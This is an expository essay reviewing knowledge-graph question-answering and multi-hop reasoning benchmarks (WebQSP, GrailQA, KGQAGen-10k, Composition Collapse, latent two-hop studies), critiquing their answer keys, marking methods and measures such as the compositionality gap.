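The study presents its ten-option test as a measure of reasoning, but a model can do well on it without reasoning. Suppose the question is (Japan, currency used, ?) and the options are the yen and nine random entities from FB15K-237. Most of the nine will be people, films, awards or places. A model that has learned which entities appear as currencies will nearly always pick the yen, even if it has learned nothing about Japan. Replacing names with random numbers doesn't prevent this, because the model can still learn that number 765 often follows relation 22.

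It is possible to estimate how well such guessing would do. Let p be the share of all entities that appear as a tail of the relation in training. If the guesser picks at random among the options that fit the relation, and the right answer is always one of them, it will be right with probability

(1 − (1 − p)^10) / (10p)

| Share of entities that fit the relation | Score from guessing by type |
|---|---|
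| 1% | 96% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 33% | 30% |
| 100% | 10% |

Most of the synthetic graphs had 10,000 entities, 100 relations and 100,000 triples. An average relation therefore had 1,000 triples and at most 1,000 different tails, so p was at most 10%, and guessing by type would score about 65% or more. This figure is rough because the relations in the test questions may have had more triples than average, which would make guessing harder, but popular entities recur as tails, which would make it easier. Wang and colleagues give no score for such a guesser, so it is hard to tell how much of a model's accuracy comes from rules.

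The same problem makes their experiments harder to interpret. Models did better on graphs with more relations, and Wang and colleagues suggest that extra relations make the rules easier to identify. But spreading 100,000 triples over 100 relations instead of 10 also means fewer entities fit each relation, so random wrong options are easier to reject. Both explanations may be partly right.

*CoDEx* (Safavi and Koutra, 2020) measured how well this kind of guessing works on FB15K-237. It used a simple program that learns nothing about individual head entities and ranks possible tails by how often they occur with the relation, leaving out those already known for that head. The program's MRR was 0.236, against 0.356 for the best trained system, even though both had to rank the right answer against all entities in the graph and not just nine. On 15% of the test triples, the trained system did no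 better than the program. One reason is that some relations are very lopsided. For example, 78% of the tails of "gender" are "male".

Safavi and Koutra also asked systems to decide whether single triples from their own Wikidata-based graphs were true. When they made the false triples by swapping in random entities, all five systems were right in 97% to 99% of cases. When they used false but plausible triples, accuracy fell to between 80% and 84%.

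The random options affect only Wang and colleagues' accuracy figures. The U-shaped curve and the 0.008-bit figure come from the test loss, which depends on the probability of the right tail and not on the nine other options. But knowing the type of answer also lowers the loss. Choosing among 14,505 entities takes about 13.8 bits of information, and choosing among 100 that fit the relation takes about 6.6, so a model that has learned only which entities fit has removed about half of the uncertainty without combining any facts.

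Graph search entropy also doesn't depend on rules. Randomly shuffling a graph's relation labels would remove most rules but leave λ unchanged. A model that only stored the graph would probably also need more parameters as the graph grew, so the straight line doesn't show on its own that the parameters were used for reasoning. Models did better when more of the training triples were deducible, which is better evidence and suggests they learned something from the rules.

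### Are the hidden triples deducible?

Wang and colleagues describe their test as completing unseen triples that follow from rules. For the synthetic graphs, their program accepts a test triple only after following each relevant rule from the head entity through the training graph and checking that the correct tail is among the entities it reaches. For FB15K-237, they say only that the test triples were held out of training, and they report no check that these triples follow from any rule.

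By Peng and Zhang's figures, a path of two or three hops in the training set connects the two entities in 90.4% of the FB15K-237 test triples, which gives a first idea of how many might be deducible. But a path alone does not establish a rule for deducing the triple, since almost any two entities in a dense graph have some connection. Two Americans, for example, are two hops apart through the United States.

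*Are Missing Links Predictable?* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2021) shows that some FB15K-237 questions can't be answered by following a chain of facts. One asks where a man called David is located. The answer is Florida, but the related training triples say only that he was born in Atlanta and is American. Another asks for a month in which to travel to Zurich. The training set lists the other eleven months, so the answer, October, can be found by elimination. According to Safavi and Koutra, about 12.7% of the test queries use relations with a fixed set of answers like this. Many of these relations come from joining the relations on either side of a mediator node.

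Cao and colleagues counted the deducible triples in one of Safavi and Koutra's graphs, which has the same kind of random split as FB15K-237. They used a program to find rules in a much larger set of Wikidata triples and kept only the validation and test triples that some rule could produce. This left 7,050 of 20,622 triples, or about a third. They didn't do this for FB15K-237, where the share may differ, and a better search for rules might find more deducible triples. But probably not nearly all of FB15K-237's test triples are deducible, so a model's score on them mixes deduction with guessing in unknown proportions.

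Liu and colleagues designed tests to separate the two. They choose rules first, then put the premises and many of the conclusions in the training data so that a system has the chance to learn each rule. The hidden triples are further conclusions of the same rules. The researchers also choose wrong triples that expose systems that have learned a rule only partly. For example, one rule is that if x is a parent of y and gave birth to y, then x is y's mother. A system that ignores the second condition will label every father a mother, but random wrong triples would rarely reveal this because they would seldom pair a father with his own child. All the systems they tested did significantly worse on these tests than on the standard ones.

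The synthetic graphs of Wang and colleagues already meet the first of these conditions, since every test triple follows from a rule, but they need harder wrong options. A simple solution, used by Guu and colleagues in 2015, is to rank the right answer only against entities that appear as tails of the same relation. With nine wrong options chosen this way, knowing that the answer is a currency would no longer help. A model could still gain something by favouring common tails, but to do much better it would have to use what it had learned about the head entity.

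## Answering questions with the graph supplied

When researchers supply the graph, a system only has to find the right triples and follow them, whereas in link prediction the needed triple is missing. Most tests of this kind use WebQSP, ComplexWebQuestions and GrailQA, three question sets built on Freebase. Each question has a formal database query, and the answer key is whatever that query returns from the frozen graph.

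### From query to question

WebQSP began as 5,810 questions collected from Google's search suggestions. For *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, Yih, Richardson and colleagues (2016) asked five people who knew Freebase well to turn each question into a query. The annotator picked the entity named in the question, then the relation that led from it to the answer, then any further conditions. For "who voiced meg on family guy?", the entity is the character Meg Griffin. The relation leads through a mediator node to the people who have played Meg, and two conditions on that node keep only voice roles in *Family Guy*. Software assembled these choices into a query in SPARQL, the standard language for querying graphs. The annotators gave up on 1,073 questions, such as "where did romans go?", which left 4,737.

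*The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions* (Talmor and Berant, 2018) describes a program that makes WebQSP queries harder by extending them in one of four ways. About 45% of the results are compositions, in which a description replaces an entity's name. "What is the currency of Japan?" could become "What is the currency of the country whose capital is Tokyo?", which adds a hop. Another 45% are conjunctions, which add a condition that only some of the original answers meet. The rest add a comparison or a superlative.

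One of their questions is about countries, and it went through these steps:

1. The original query asks which countries border Mexico, and returns the United States, Guatemala and Belize.
2. The program finds a number that Freebase records for all the answers, here the size of the army, and adds a filter that keeps only armies smaller than 1,050.
3. A template adds the new condition to the original question in stiff but understandable English.
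4. A paid online worker rewrites the result as "Which of the countries bordering Mexico have an army size of less than 1050?", and one or two others check it.
5. The program runs the extended query on Freebase and stores the result as the answer key.

The program accepts a filter only if it removes some of the answers and leaves others. A "less than" filter therefore always leaves the country with the smallest army, which here is Belize. A model can name Belize because it is the smallest of Mexico's neighbours, without knowing the size of any army. The question also has no bridge entity, since the filter shortens a list instead of adding a hop.

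GrailQA starts from the graph rather than from people's questions. In *Beyond I.I.D*, Gu, Sadler and colleagues (2020) had a program generate random queries with up to four relations. A graduate student rejected the 13.5% that no real user would plausibly ask, and others wrote a question for each of the rest. Online workers reworded these questions, and the program then swapped in other entities of the same type, producing 64,331 questions from 4,969 basic queries. Some of the answers mean little outside Freebase. For example, the answer key gives 20,104 as the number of Netflix titles that share a genre with *The Big Hustle*.

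GrailQA also sorts its test questions by how much they differ from the training questions. Some closely resemble the training questions, some combine familiar relations in a new way, and some use relations that never occurred in training. In the second group, for example, a system trained on questions about who produced a play and questions about how many people a theatre holds might get a question that needs both.

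Questions with four hops are rare in all these sets. In GrailQA, 69% of the questions use a single relation and only 127 use four. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, removed the single-hop questions from the 3,531 in the ComplexWebQuestions test set. Of the 1,421 left, 35 took more than two hops. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding on Graphs*, found that the shortest path from the entity in the question to the answer was longer than one hop for 28.58% of their ComplexWebQuestions sample and only 2.01% of their WebQSP sample. The shortest path sometimes bypasses the intended one, like the nationality link in the question about Atef Sedki, so these figures understate how many hops the question writers had in mind. But a high score on WebQSP is mainly evidence that a system can look up single facts.

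### How a system finds its answer

Freebase is far too large to fit into a language model's input, so a system has to pick out the useful part. *STEM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system that does this. In one example, the system has to find the arena of the team whose mascot is Clutch the Bear.

1. **Plan.** A language model that they trained for the purpose splits the question into statements of one fact each, with placeholders for unknown entities: "ENT1's mascot is Clutch the Bear" and "ENT1's arena stadium is ENT2".
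2. **Translate.** A second trained model rewrites each statement as a triple that uses Freebase's own relation names. A hockey player's "position", for example, becomes `ice_hockey.hockey_player.hockey_position`.
3. **Retrieve.** A small neural network marks the entities that probably matter. Starting from Clutch the Bear, the program then looks for real triples that match the planned ones.
4. **Answer.** The program writes the matching triples out as text and gives them to a language model such as GPT-4o along with the question. The team is the Houston Rockets, so the answer is the Toyota Center.

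In the retrieval step, each candidate triple gets the score

score = similarity(planned triple, candidate triple) + ½ if the candidate lies in the marked part of the graph

and the program adds up the scores along the path. If the question has one answer, it follows only the best triple at each step. If there are several, it keeps every triple above a threshold.

With GPT-4o, STEM's first answer was in the answer key (a measure called Hit@1) for 90.9% of WebQSP questions and 74.1% of ComplexWebQuestions questions. Without the bonuses for marked entities and triples, the scores fell to 86.3% and 63.9%. Yu and colleagues took a ready-made subset of Freebase for each question, and a list of the question's entities, from an earlier system called RoG. The scores therefore don't measure how well STEM would find Clutch the Bear among Freebase's tens of millions of topics.

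The bonuses help because a triple can look right on its own and be wrong for the question. In *Enhancing Complex Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs through Evidence Pattern Retrieval*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2024) give the example "What country, containing Stahuis, does Germany border?" The answer is the Netherlands. Austria also borders Germany, and the triples around it use almost the same relations, so a system that scores triples one by one can easily choose it. Their method first chooses a pattern that ties both conditions to the same unknown country, then extracts triples that fit. This raised the scores of systems of this type on ComplexWebQuestions by more than ten points.

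Li and colleagues let the language model write the path, but their software blocks any triple that is not in the graph or does not include an entity the path has already reached. They compared this with ordinary written reasoning steps on 2WikiMultihop, where every question needs several facts. The block reduced the share of invalid triples that Llama 3.1 8B wrote for two-hop questions from 13% to zero. Agreement with the correct path rose less, from 76% to 80%, because a path can consist entirely of real triples and still lead away from the answer.

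### Four abilities in one score

To answer the Stahuis question from the graph, a system has to understand that "containing" and "border" describe the same country, retrieve the triples about Stahuis and about Germany's neighbours, and follow them to the country they share. A language model that ignored the graph would still have a good chance of being right, because "stadhuis" is Dutch for town hall and only two of Germany's neighbours, the Netherlands and Belgium, have large Dutch-speaking populations.

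The simplest control is to ask the same model the same questions without the graph. Yu and colleagues report that GPT-4o, when it could write out its steps, got 74.1% on WebQSP and 59.4% on ComplexWebQuestions from memory alone. With the memory score as the baseline b, the formula from the currency example gives (90.9 − 74.1) / (100 − 74.1), or 65%, for WebQSP and 36% for the harder ComplexWebQuestions. These are the shares of the questions GPT-4o missed on its own that it got right with the graph. The calculation assumes that the graph never turned a right answer into a wrong one, so the true shares are probably a little higher.

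FreebaseQA matches trivia questions from public sources, such as which ocean Madeira is in, to Freebase triples, and people checked the matches. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* reports that GPT-4o answered 90.39% of the questions correctly with no graph, even under strict text matching. Supplying a graph could therefore raise its accuracy by less than ten percentage points, even with perfect retrieval.

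Models also use their memory when they are given a graph. Li and colleagues found that their models answered from memory whenever the graph contained no plausible answer, so they removed such questions from their tests. Yu and colleagues note that memory may also affect their own comparisons. When they kept RoG's retrieval fixed and replaced its language model, Llama 2 7B, with GPT-4o, RoG's score on ComplexWebQuestions rose from 61.4% to 69.6%. GPT-4o may have used the triples better, or it may have recalled more answers from memory. They therefore also measured how much of the correct path their retrieved triples covered, which doesn't depend on the model's memory. Coverage on ComplexWebQuestions was 74% for questions with one answer and 52% for those with ten or more.

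### Questions newer than the model

Another way to keep memory out is to write questions about facts that are more recent than the model's training data. (Renaming the entities, which also works, raises issues of its own.) Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, first measured how much the date matters. They put film and sports questions written in March 2024 to three Qwen models, with no documents or graph:

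| Model | Training data ends | Film questions | Sports questions | Sports questions about fast-changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B | June 2023 | 24% | 16% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | October 2023 | 34% | 24% | 12% |
| Qwen3 32B | Mid-2024 | 44% | 33% | 27% |

The newer models are also better overall, but their ratings on a general leaderboard rose by only 7% over the same period. The two older models gave *Dune* as Denis Villeneuve's latest film, and the newest gave *Dune: Part Two*.

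Lin and colleagues then built HybridRAG-Bench, a program that generates new tests on demand. A user chooses a subject and a range of dates, and the program collects scientific papers from that period. A language model extracts triples from the papers, and the program samples paths through the resulting graph. A language model then turns each path and its supporting passages into a question that leaves out the intermediate entities. The researchers made three tests, on artificial intelligence, governance and policy, and bioinformatics, with 2,869 questions in all. People checked 300 of the questions and judged 92% of the answers correct.

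Without documents, seven models scored between 20% and 44%, depending on the model, the subject and the style of prompt. With the best retrieval system, EvoReasoner, the largest model, DeepSeek V3.2, reached 69% to 76%. (EvoReasoner comes from the same earlier paper as the tool that built the graphs, which may have given it an advantage.)

Some of the questions can still be answered without retrieval. On the artificial intelligence test, Qwen2.5 72B used written steps and no documents and got 87% right on questions about what would happen if a method or condition in a paper were different. A cautious, sensible guess is apparently enough for these. On ordinary multi-hop questions, the same model got 26% without documents and 66% with EvoReasoner. The 26% is the better guide to how much the model can answer from memory or by guessing. New papers also repeat many old facts, so some of a recent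 paper's contents may already be in the model's training data.

### An audit of the answer keys

All these scores assume that the answer keys are right. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* reports what happened when people checked them by hand. Two annotators independently reviewed each of more than 1,000 questions from 16 datasets and settled their disagreements by discussion. They put average correctness at 57%. For the Freebase sets, the statistical uncertainty follows from the size of each sample. If a share p of n questions is correct, the 95% margin is roughly

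±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

| Dataset | Questions checked | Judged correct | 95% interval | Makers' own check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 100 | 52% | 42–62% | 94% of 50 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 300 | 49.33% | 44–55% | None reported |
| GrailQA | 60 | 30% | 18–42% | 97% of 100 |

WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions are therefore indistinguishable in quality. GrailQA looks worse than either, though the margin of error is wide. The audit lists 60 questions for FreebaseQA but reports a score of 98.67%, which 60 questions can't produce, since one error would give 98.33%.

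Chance can't explain the gap between the auditors' findings and the makers', who were checking different things. Gu and colleagues checked whether the wording of a GrailQA question matched its query. Yih and colleagues told their annotators to write the right query as if Freebase were complete and correct. The auditors compared the answers with the facts as of 2025, and also flagged questions that were vague, trivial or impossible to answer. A dataset can therefore pass the makers' checks and fail the audit without anyone having made a mistake.

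The flawed examples in the audit show how much this matters:

| Question | Answer key | Auditors' objection | Right for the frozen graph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the president of Peru now? (WebQSP) | Ollanta Humala | Out of date | Yes, he held office until July 2016 |
| Who is Khloe Kardashian's husband? (WebQSP) | Lamar Odom | Out of date | Yes, they divorced in 2016 |
| Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis? (WebQSP) | 2005 | A year, not a place | No |
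| When did Michael Jordan return to the NBA? (WebQSP) | 1984 | He made his debut that year and returned in 1995 | No |
| What fossil specimen dates from the Eocene? (GrailQA) | *Darwinius masillae* | Many others do too | Probably, since the key comes from a query on the graph |

Other answer keys are clearly wrong. One question in ComplexWebQuestions asks for the time zone of a place in the Central Western time zone, but its answer key lists three forms of government.

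The auditors were also sometimes wrong. They rejected a ComplexWebQuestions question about the husband of "Notes from My Travels" because they believed that no such book existed. An online worker had garbled the wording, but the answer key, Brad Pitt, was right, since Angelina Jolie wrote the book and was married to Pitt when Freebase was frozen. The auditors also dismissed a GrailQA question about a time zone 12.75 hours ahead of UTC because it "is not a standard offset", but the Chatham Islands in New Zealand use it.

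The audit gives one correctness rate for each dataset, not broken down by type of error, so it doesn't show how many of the "wrong" keys were right for the frozen graph. The systems' scores allow a rough estimate for WebQSP. STEM's first answer matched the key on 90.9% of questions, and the auditors found fault with 48%. Even if every one of STEM's misses fell on a faulty question, at least 90.9 + 48 − 100, or about 39%, of all questions were both faulty and matched. That is about four fifths of the faulty questions, and the share is at least three quarters at either end of the sampling interval.

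So most of the faulty keys contain an answer that a system reading Freebase also picks. This suggests that the keys are out of date or incomplete rather than nonsense, but it doesn't prove it. Hit@1 requires only one match in a list that may be very long (the key for a question about Charles Darwin's book has 153 entries), and a system trained on WebQSP can also learn its annotators' habits.

Whether these answer keys are a problem depends on what a researcher wants to measure. If the task is to answer from the supplied graph, Humala is correct, and a model that names a newer president of Peru has not done the task, even though its answer is more current. If the task is to answer about the world, the key penalises the better answer. WebQSP does not specify which task is intended.

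### Marking by exact match

A correct answer can also be marked wrong because its wording differs from the answer key. One WebQSP question asks what the Australian dollar is called, and the key is "AUD", so "Australian dollar" scores zero under exact match, the usual marking method. "Mobile, Alabama" would also score zero as the home of the American football player JaMarcus Russell, because the key has only "Mobile".

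The audit also introduced a new dataset, KGQAGen-10k, and tried a second marking method on it. If an answer fails the exact match, GPT-4o-mini decides whether it means the same as the answer key. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 45.3% to 54.2% when it had only the question. When it also had the relevant triples, the gain was just 2.4 points, because the triples contain the key's exact spelling and the model can copy it. Exact match therefore exaggerates the benefit of the graph, which in this experiment appeared to be 37 points by exact match and 31 with the more lenient marking.

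### A replacement built on Wikidata

KGQAGen-10k is an attempt to avoid the faults of earlier datasets. It starts from 16,000 entities on Wikipedia's list of its most important articles. For each one, a program collects about 15 neighbouring triples from Wikidata, and GPT-4.1 judges whether they are enough for a clear question of at least two hops. If not, the model names entities to explore further, and the program adds their triples. The model's instructions favour specific entities over general ones such as countries, so from the Nobel Prize it should explore Alfred Nobel before Norway. Questions that pass through a country, like the Kurosawa example, are therefore probably rare.

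Once GPT-4.1 has enough information, it writes the question, the answer, the triples that support the answer, and a SPARQL query. The program runs the query on Wikidata and compares the result with the model's answer. If they differ, GPT-4o-mini gets up to three attempts to repair the query, and the program discards the question if all three fail. This process kept 10,787 of 15,451 questions. The same team checked 300 and found 289 correct (96.3%, with a margin of error of about two points). As with PAT-Questions, anyone can rerun the queries to update the answers.

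Running the query shows that the answer is in Wikidata, but only the hand check tests whether the English question means the same as the query.

The scores help to pull the four abilities apart, because the researchers gave some models nothing, some a graph to search, and some exactly the triples that support the answer. These are accuracies with the more lenient marking:

| What the model had | Llama 2 7B | GPT-4o |
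|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 12.3% | 54.2% |
| A graph to search | 27.3% (RoG) | 60.2% (PoG) |
| Exactly the supporting triples | 73.8% | 84.9% |

GPT-4o gained only 6 points when it searched the graph and another 25 when it was given the right triples, so retrieval was the main weakness. Memory matters much less once a model has the right triples. With them, Llama 2 7B came within about 11 points of GPT-4o, even though it could answer almost none of the questions from memory.

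But the last row is weak evidence about whether a model can follow a path, because the supporting triples include only those needed to justify the answer. A two-hop chain contains three entities, and the question usually names one. A model that picked one of the other two at random would be right half the time, and one that always picked the last would do better. A fairer test of path-following would mix the supporting triples with misleading ones like those about Austria.

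GPT-4.1, the strongest model tested without a graph, scored 57.0%. It had also written the questions, which may have helped. All the models date from April 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well answer more questions from memory.

### Marking the steps as well as the answer

A graph contains the path to an answer as well as the answer itself, so a program can check each step a model writes. Nguyen and colleagues did this in 2024 with six models, from Mistral 7B to ChatGPT. Without access to the graph, the models answered multi-hop questions from ComplexWebQuestions and GrailQA by chain of thought, writing one fact per step.

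The program represents each written step as a list of numbers and finds the Freebase triple whose own list is most similar. It averages this similarity with two measures of how well the names of the head and tail entities appear in the step:

score = (similarity + head match + tail match) / 3

A step that scores below 0.7 counts as a factual error. If all the steps pass, the program checks that each one starts where the previous one ended, then that the last one reaches the answer. For a question about Justin Bieber's brother, a valid path runs from Justin to his father, Jeremy Bieber, and from Jeremy to Jaxon Bieber. A model that wrote only "Jaxon" would get credit for the answer but not for the path.

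| Model | Right answers, ComplexWebQuestions | Valid paths, ComplexWebQuestions | Right answers, GrailQA | Valid paths, GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.5 | 25.2 | 16.4 | 2.1 |
| Vicuna 33B | 44.5 | 15.9 | 18.3 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 2.9 |
| ChatGPT | 49.9 | 37.1 | 23.7 | 4.2 |

(The figures are F1 scores, which also take account of refusals and answers in the wrong format.)

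Every model gave more right answers than valid paths, by an average of about 16 points on both datasets. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models often reach a right answer by wrong reasoning, and that the gap grows with model size, perhaps because large models have already learned the answer. The GrailQA results support the second claim, but it is doubtful on ComplexWebQuestions, where ChatGPT's gap of 12.7 points is smaller than the 13.0 of the much smaller Qwen 14B.

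The program's errors account for part of the gap. Two people checked 100 of ChatGPT's responses to ComplexWebQuestions. The program had found 83.9% of the paths they considered valid, and 95.4% of the paths it accepted were valid. It therefore accepts about 0.88 paths for every valid one. Correcting for this raises ChatGPT's figure from 37.1 to roughly 42 and shrinks the gap from about 13 points to 8, but the correction is uncertain because it is based on only 100 responses.

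Freebase also has gaps, such as missing birthplaces, so a model that correctly states where somebody was born may be marked wrong because no triple matches. This probably explains some of the very low path scores on GrailQA, which includes many obscure entities. The check can also be too lenient, because it accepts any path whose triples are real and connect the question to the answer, even if they are not the ones the question is about. For example, a model that used the nationality path in the question about Atef Sedki would pass.

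## Combining remembered facts without written steps

The models that Nguyen and colleagues tested wrote down their steps. When a model reasons latently, without writing its steps, a tester sees only the answers and has to judge from many of them whether the model combined remembered facts.

Researchers care whether models need written steps partly because each step takes computing time and money. They also care because people can read written steps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) argues that if models fail at simple two-hop questions without written steps, they may also have to write out the complex reasoning needed to cause serious harm.

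### Two measures from one table

Suppose a tester has 1,000 two-hop questions like the one about Kurosawa's currency. The tester asks a model for each single fact on its own (Kurosawa's nationality, Japan's currency). Then, in a fresh conversation, the tester asks the two-hop question and allows no written steps. The results, which are invented, look like this:

| | Two-hop answer right | Two-hop answer wrong | Total |
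|---|---|---|---|
| Model knows both facts | 420 | 280 | 700 |
| Model lacks at least one fact | 80 | 220 | 300 |
| **Total** | **500** | **500** | **1,000** |

Let K be the number of questions for which the model knows both facts, and C the number of those that it also answers correctly when it has to combine them. Then:

latent composability = C / K = 420 / 700 = 60%

compositionality gap = (K − C) / K = 280 / 700 = 40%

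The two always add up to 100%. Plain accuracy is 50% (500 out of 1,000), but it doesn't separate what the model knows from what it can combine. A model would also score 50% if it knew both facts for only 500 questions and combined them every time, or if it knew all the facts and combined them half the time. Only the single-fact questions can distinguish these cases.

The 80 right answers in the second row don't show that the model combined two known facts, because it failed to give at least one of those facts when asked for it separately. Some answers may be guesses, such as "yen" for a person with a Japanese-sounding name, and the model may have read others in full during training. It may also have known the missing fact but stumbled over the wording of the single-fact question, in which case it could have combined the two facts after all.

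These 80 answers give a rough idea of how often the same thing happens in the first row. The model got 80 of 300 questions right (27%) without knowing both facts. If guessing and direct recall worked equally well on the other 700, the formula from the currency example gives

k = (0.60 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) ≈ 45%

so the model would have combined facts on about 320 questions and not 420. The real number could be lower still, since the people and places a model knows best are also the ones for which some text probably states the answer outright. It could also be higher, if many of the 80 come from badly worded single-fact questions.

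Khandelwal and Pavlick credit the term "compositionality gap" to Press and colleagues (2022), who tested the GPT-3 family on two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts. The models consistently failed to combine facts that they could give separately. Later papers don't always compute the gap in the same way. Khandelwal and Pavlick define it in their text as the proportion of examples where the model gets both hops right and the combination wrong. Taken literally, that would be 280 of the 1,000 questions in the invented example, or 28%, but their charts divide by only the questions with both hops right, which gives 40%. *Composition Collapse* describes the gap as the drop from single-hop to multi-hop accuracy, which in the same example is between 20 and 35 points, depending on whether the model lacks one fact or both for each of the other 300 questions. Published gaps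 are therefore hard to compare without checking how each was calculated.

### Checking that the model knows the facts

One right answer to a single-fact question is weak evidence that a model knows the fact. Suppose a model recalls each fact for only 80% of the possible wordings of a question. If a tester checks each fact once, the model will get both facts right for 64% of the two-hop questions. Those two-hop questions word the facts differently again, so the model will recall both facts for only 64% of them. The tester will measure a gap of 36% even if the model combines facts perfectly whenever it recalls them.

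*Composition Collapse* deals with this through what it calls a double-gate protocol. One of its questions is which came first, the telephone or powered flight. The procedure runs as follows:

1. List the facts the question needs. Here they are the dates 1876 and 1903.
2. Ask for each fact in several different wordings, and keep the question only if the model is right every time. This is the atomic gate.
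3. Ask each part of the question by itself, and keep the question only if every answer is right. This is the sub-question gate.
4. Ask the whole question.

The residual composition failure is the share of surviving questions that the model still gets wrong. It is the compositionality gap with a stricter standard for K. Using the sub-question gate alone raised the measured failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 points, depending on the model.

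The benchmark has 390 questions built from 79 dated events. The researchers tried it on six open models with between 7 and 13 billion parameters. They also tried base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training in answering questions. Fewer than five questions per level of difficulty survived the gates for any base model, so a tester who blamed their errors on poor combining would have been wrong. Three of the further-trained models knew the facts about equally well and still differed widely on questions that needed two facts:

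| Model | Main form of further training | Facts recalled reliably | Two-fact questions failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Rewards for correct final answers | 87.7% | 0 of 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Human ratings of answers | 89.9% | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| DeepHermes 3 | Imitation of written reasoning | 88.0% | 9 of 19 (47%) |

These are small samples. No failures in 17 questions is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 20%, so Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 may be equally good. But the difference between Qwen3 and DeepHermes is too large to be luck.

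DeepHermes starts from a different base model, though, so its training may not be the whole reason. The researchers therefore trained copies of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on the same questions with the same amount of computing, varying only the method. Before this training, the model failed 70% of four-fact questions. Rewarding right answers lowered the failure rate to 25%, while having the model imitate written reasoning raised it to 77%. Reliable recall of the facts changed by less than three points in both cases. Training can therefore change how well a model combines facts with little effect on what it knows, which is good evidence that these are separate abilities.

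Training on shorter questions helped only slightly with longer ones. The model trained on two-fact and four-fact questions still failed 74% of eight-fact questions, down from 81% before. Longer training that included eight-fact questions cut the failure rate to 36%.

Most of the questions, however, ask a model to sort events by date or to pick those that fall in some period, so a question that needs eight facts does not need eight hops. To order four events, the model needs four dates, which it can recall independently, and there is no bridge entity. Difficulty also depends heavily on the kind of question. With four facts, Qwen3 failed 39% of questions about which events came after a given one and 93% of questions that asked for a full ranking. In a small trial on mixed subjects, it failed 21% of two-fact questions, compared with none of the two-fact questions about dates.

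The figures also don't strictly measure latent reasoning, since the prompt let the models write one to four sentences before answering. When the researchers let Qwen3 write up to about 16,000 tokens (word fragments), it correctly answered 70% to 75% of the longer questions it had failed before. Of the 251 apparent failures they examined, 70 were formatting or marking problems in which the model's reasoning was largely sound. The true failure rates are therefore somewhat lower than the published ones.

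### The gap across tasks and model sizes

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap on 18 tasks. Nine of them chain two facts about the world, such as going from a film to its director to the director's birth year, or from a product to its maker to the maker's chief executive. The other nine need no such facts. For example, a model has to add 100 to a number and double the result, or find the opposite of an English word and translate it into Spanish.

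Their prompts don't name the relations. After ten solved examples, the model sees only "Cape Fear" and has to infer from the examples that it should give the birth year of the film's director (1942, for Martin Scorsese). The researchers chose this format because a sentence like "The birth year of the director of Cape Fear is" might lead the model to work in steps. But a model may then fail because it has misunderstood the task. When they added an instruction to each prompt, the gap shrank faster as models grew, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it, although a clear gap remained overall.

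To keep the questions fair, they also picked well-known subjects with a single correct answer and left out parks and landmarks in capital cities, since a model could name the city without first identifying the country.

When Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters could recall both facts, it failed to combine them in 20% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. Across the 18 tasks, the share of examples for which it could recall both facts did not correlate (r² = 0.00) with the share for which it also combined them correctly. Single-fact scores alone would not have predicted which two-hop tasks the model would do well on.

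To compare models, they used four of the tasks with 100 examples each:

| Model | Compositionality gap | Could it write steps first? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% | No |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% | No |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 74% | No |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 49% | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% | Yes, up to 2,000 tokens |
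| GPT-4o | 49% | No |
| o4-mini | 18% | Yes, up to 2,000 tokens |

Larger models do better, but with diminishing returns, and Llama 3 did no better with 405 billion parameters than with 70 billion. The gap falls from 49% for GPT-4o to 18% for o4-mini, the largest drop between two models of the same generation. Because o4-mini could write out the intermediate step before it answered, the drop is better read as a measure of how much of the gap written steps can remove, and it isn't evidence about latent reasoning. Even that reading is uncertain, since the two are different models, and Khandelwal and Pavlick note that OpenAI doesn't disclose enough about o4-mini to explain why it does better.

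Only two of the four tasks concern facts (from a park to a capital, and from a book to its author's birth year), so these percentages partly reflect arithmetic and vocabulary. Each percentage is based on at most 400 examples, so a gap near 50% has a margin of error of at least five points either way. The true gaps for GPT-4o and OLMo 2 32B, both measured at 49%, could easily differ by a few points.

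An average over four tasks can hide wide variation. *Composition Collapse* notes that on SOCRATES, a test designed to rule out shortcuts, success varies greatly with the type of entity, even when the model knows the individual facts.

### Chains that run through numbers

Latent reasoning has improved in newer models. Ryan Greenblatt's forum post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* provides good evidence of this. The newest models it covers are Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

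A typical question in the post starts with a whole-number fact, such as an element's atomic number, someone's age at death or the number of seats in a state legislature. That number determines a second fact, such as which US state joined the union in that position, or who won a Nobel Prize or an Oscar that many years after 1900. A further hop can lead to the state's flower or motto, or to the day of the month the winner was born. One three-hop question asks for the flower of the state whose number in order of joining the union is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod.

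Greenblatt chose templates with enough possible answers that always giving the most likely one would score under 5%. Greenblatt also avoided descriptions that are almost equivalent to a name. For instance, "the 17th US president" appears so often next to "Andrew Johnson" that asking for that president's birthday is closer to a one-hop question.

The scores reported earlier for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4 depend heavily on how the prompt is set up. Greenblatt added filler after each question, a count from 1 to 300. The filler contains no information about the answer, but a model computes at every token it reads, so the extra tokens let it do more processing before it answers.

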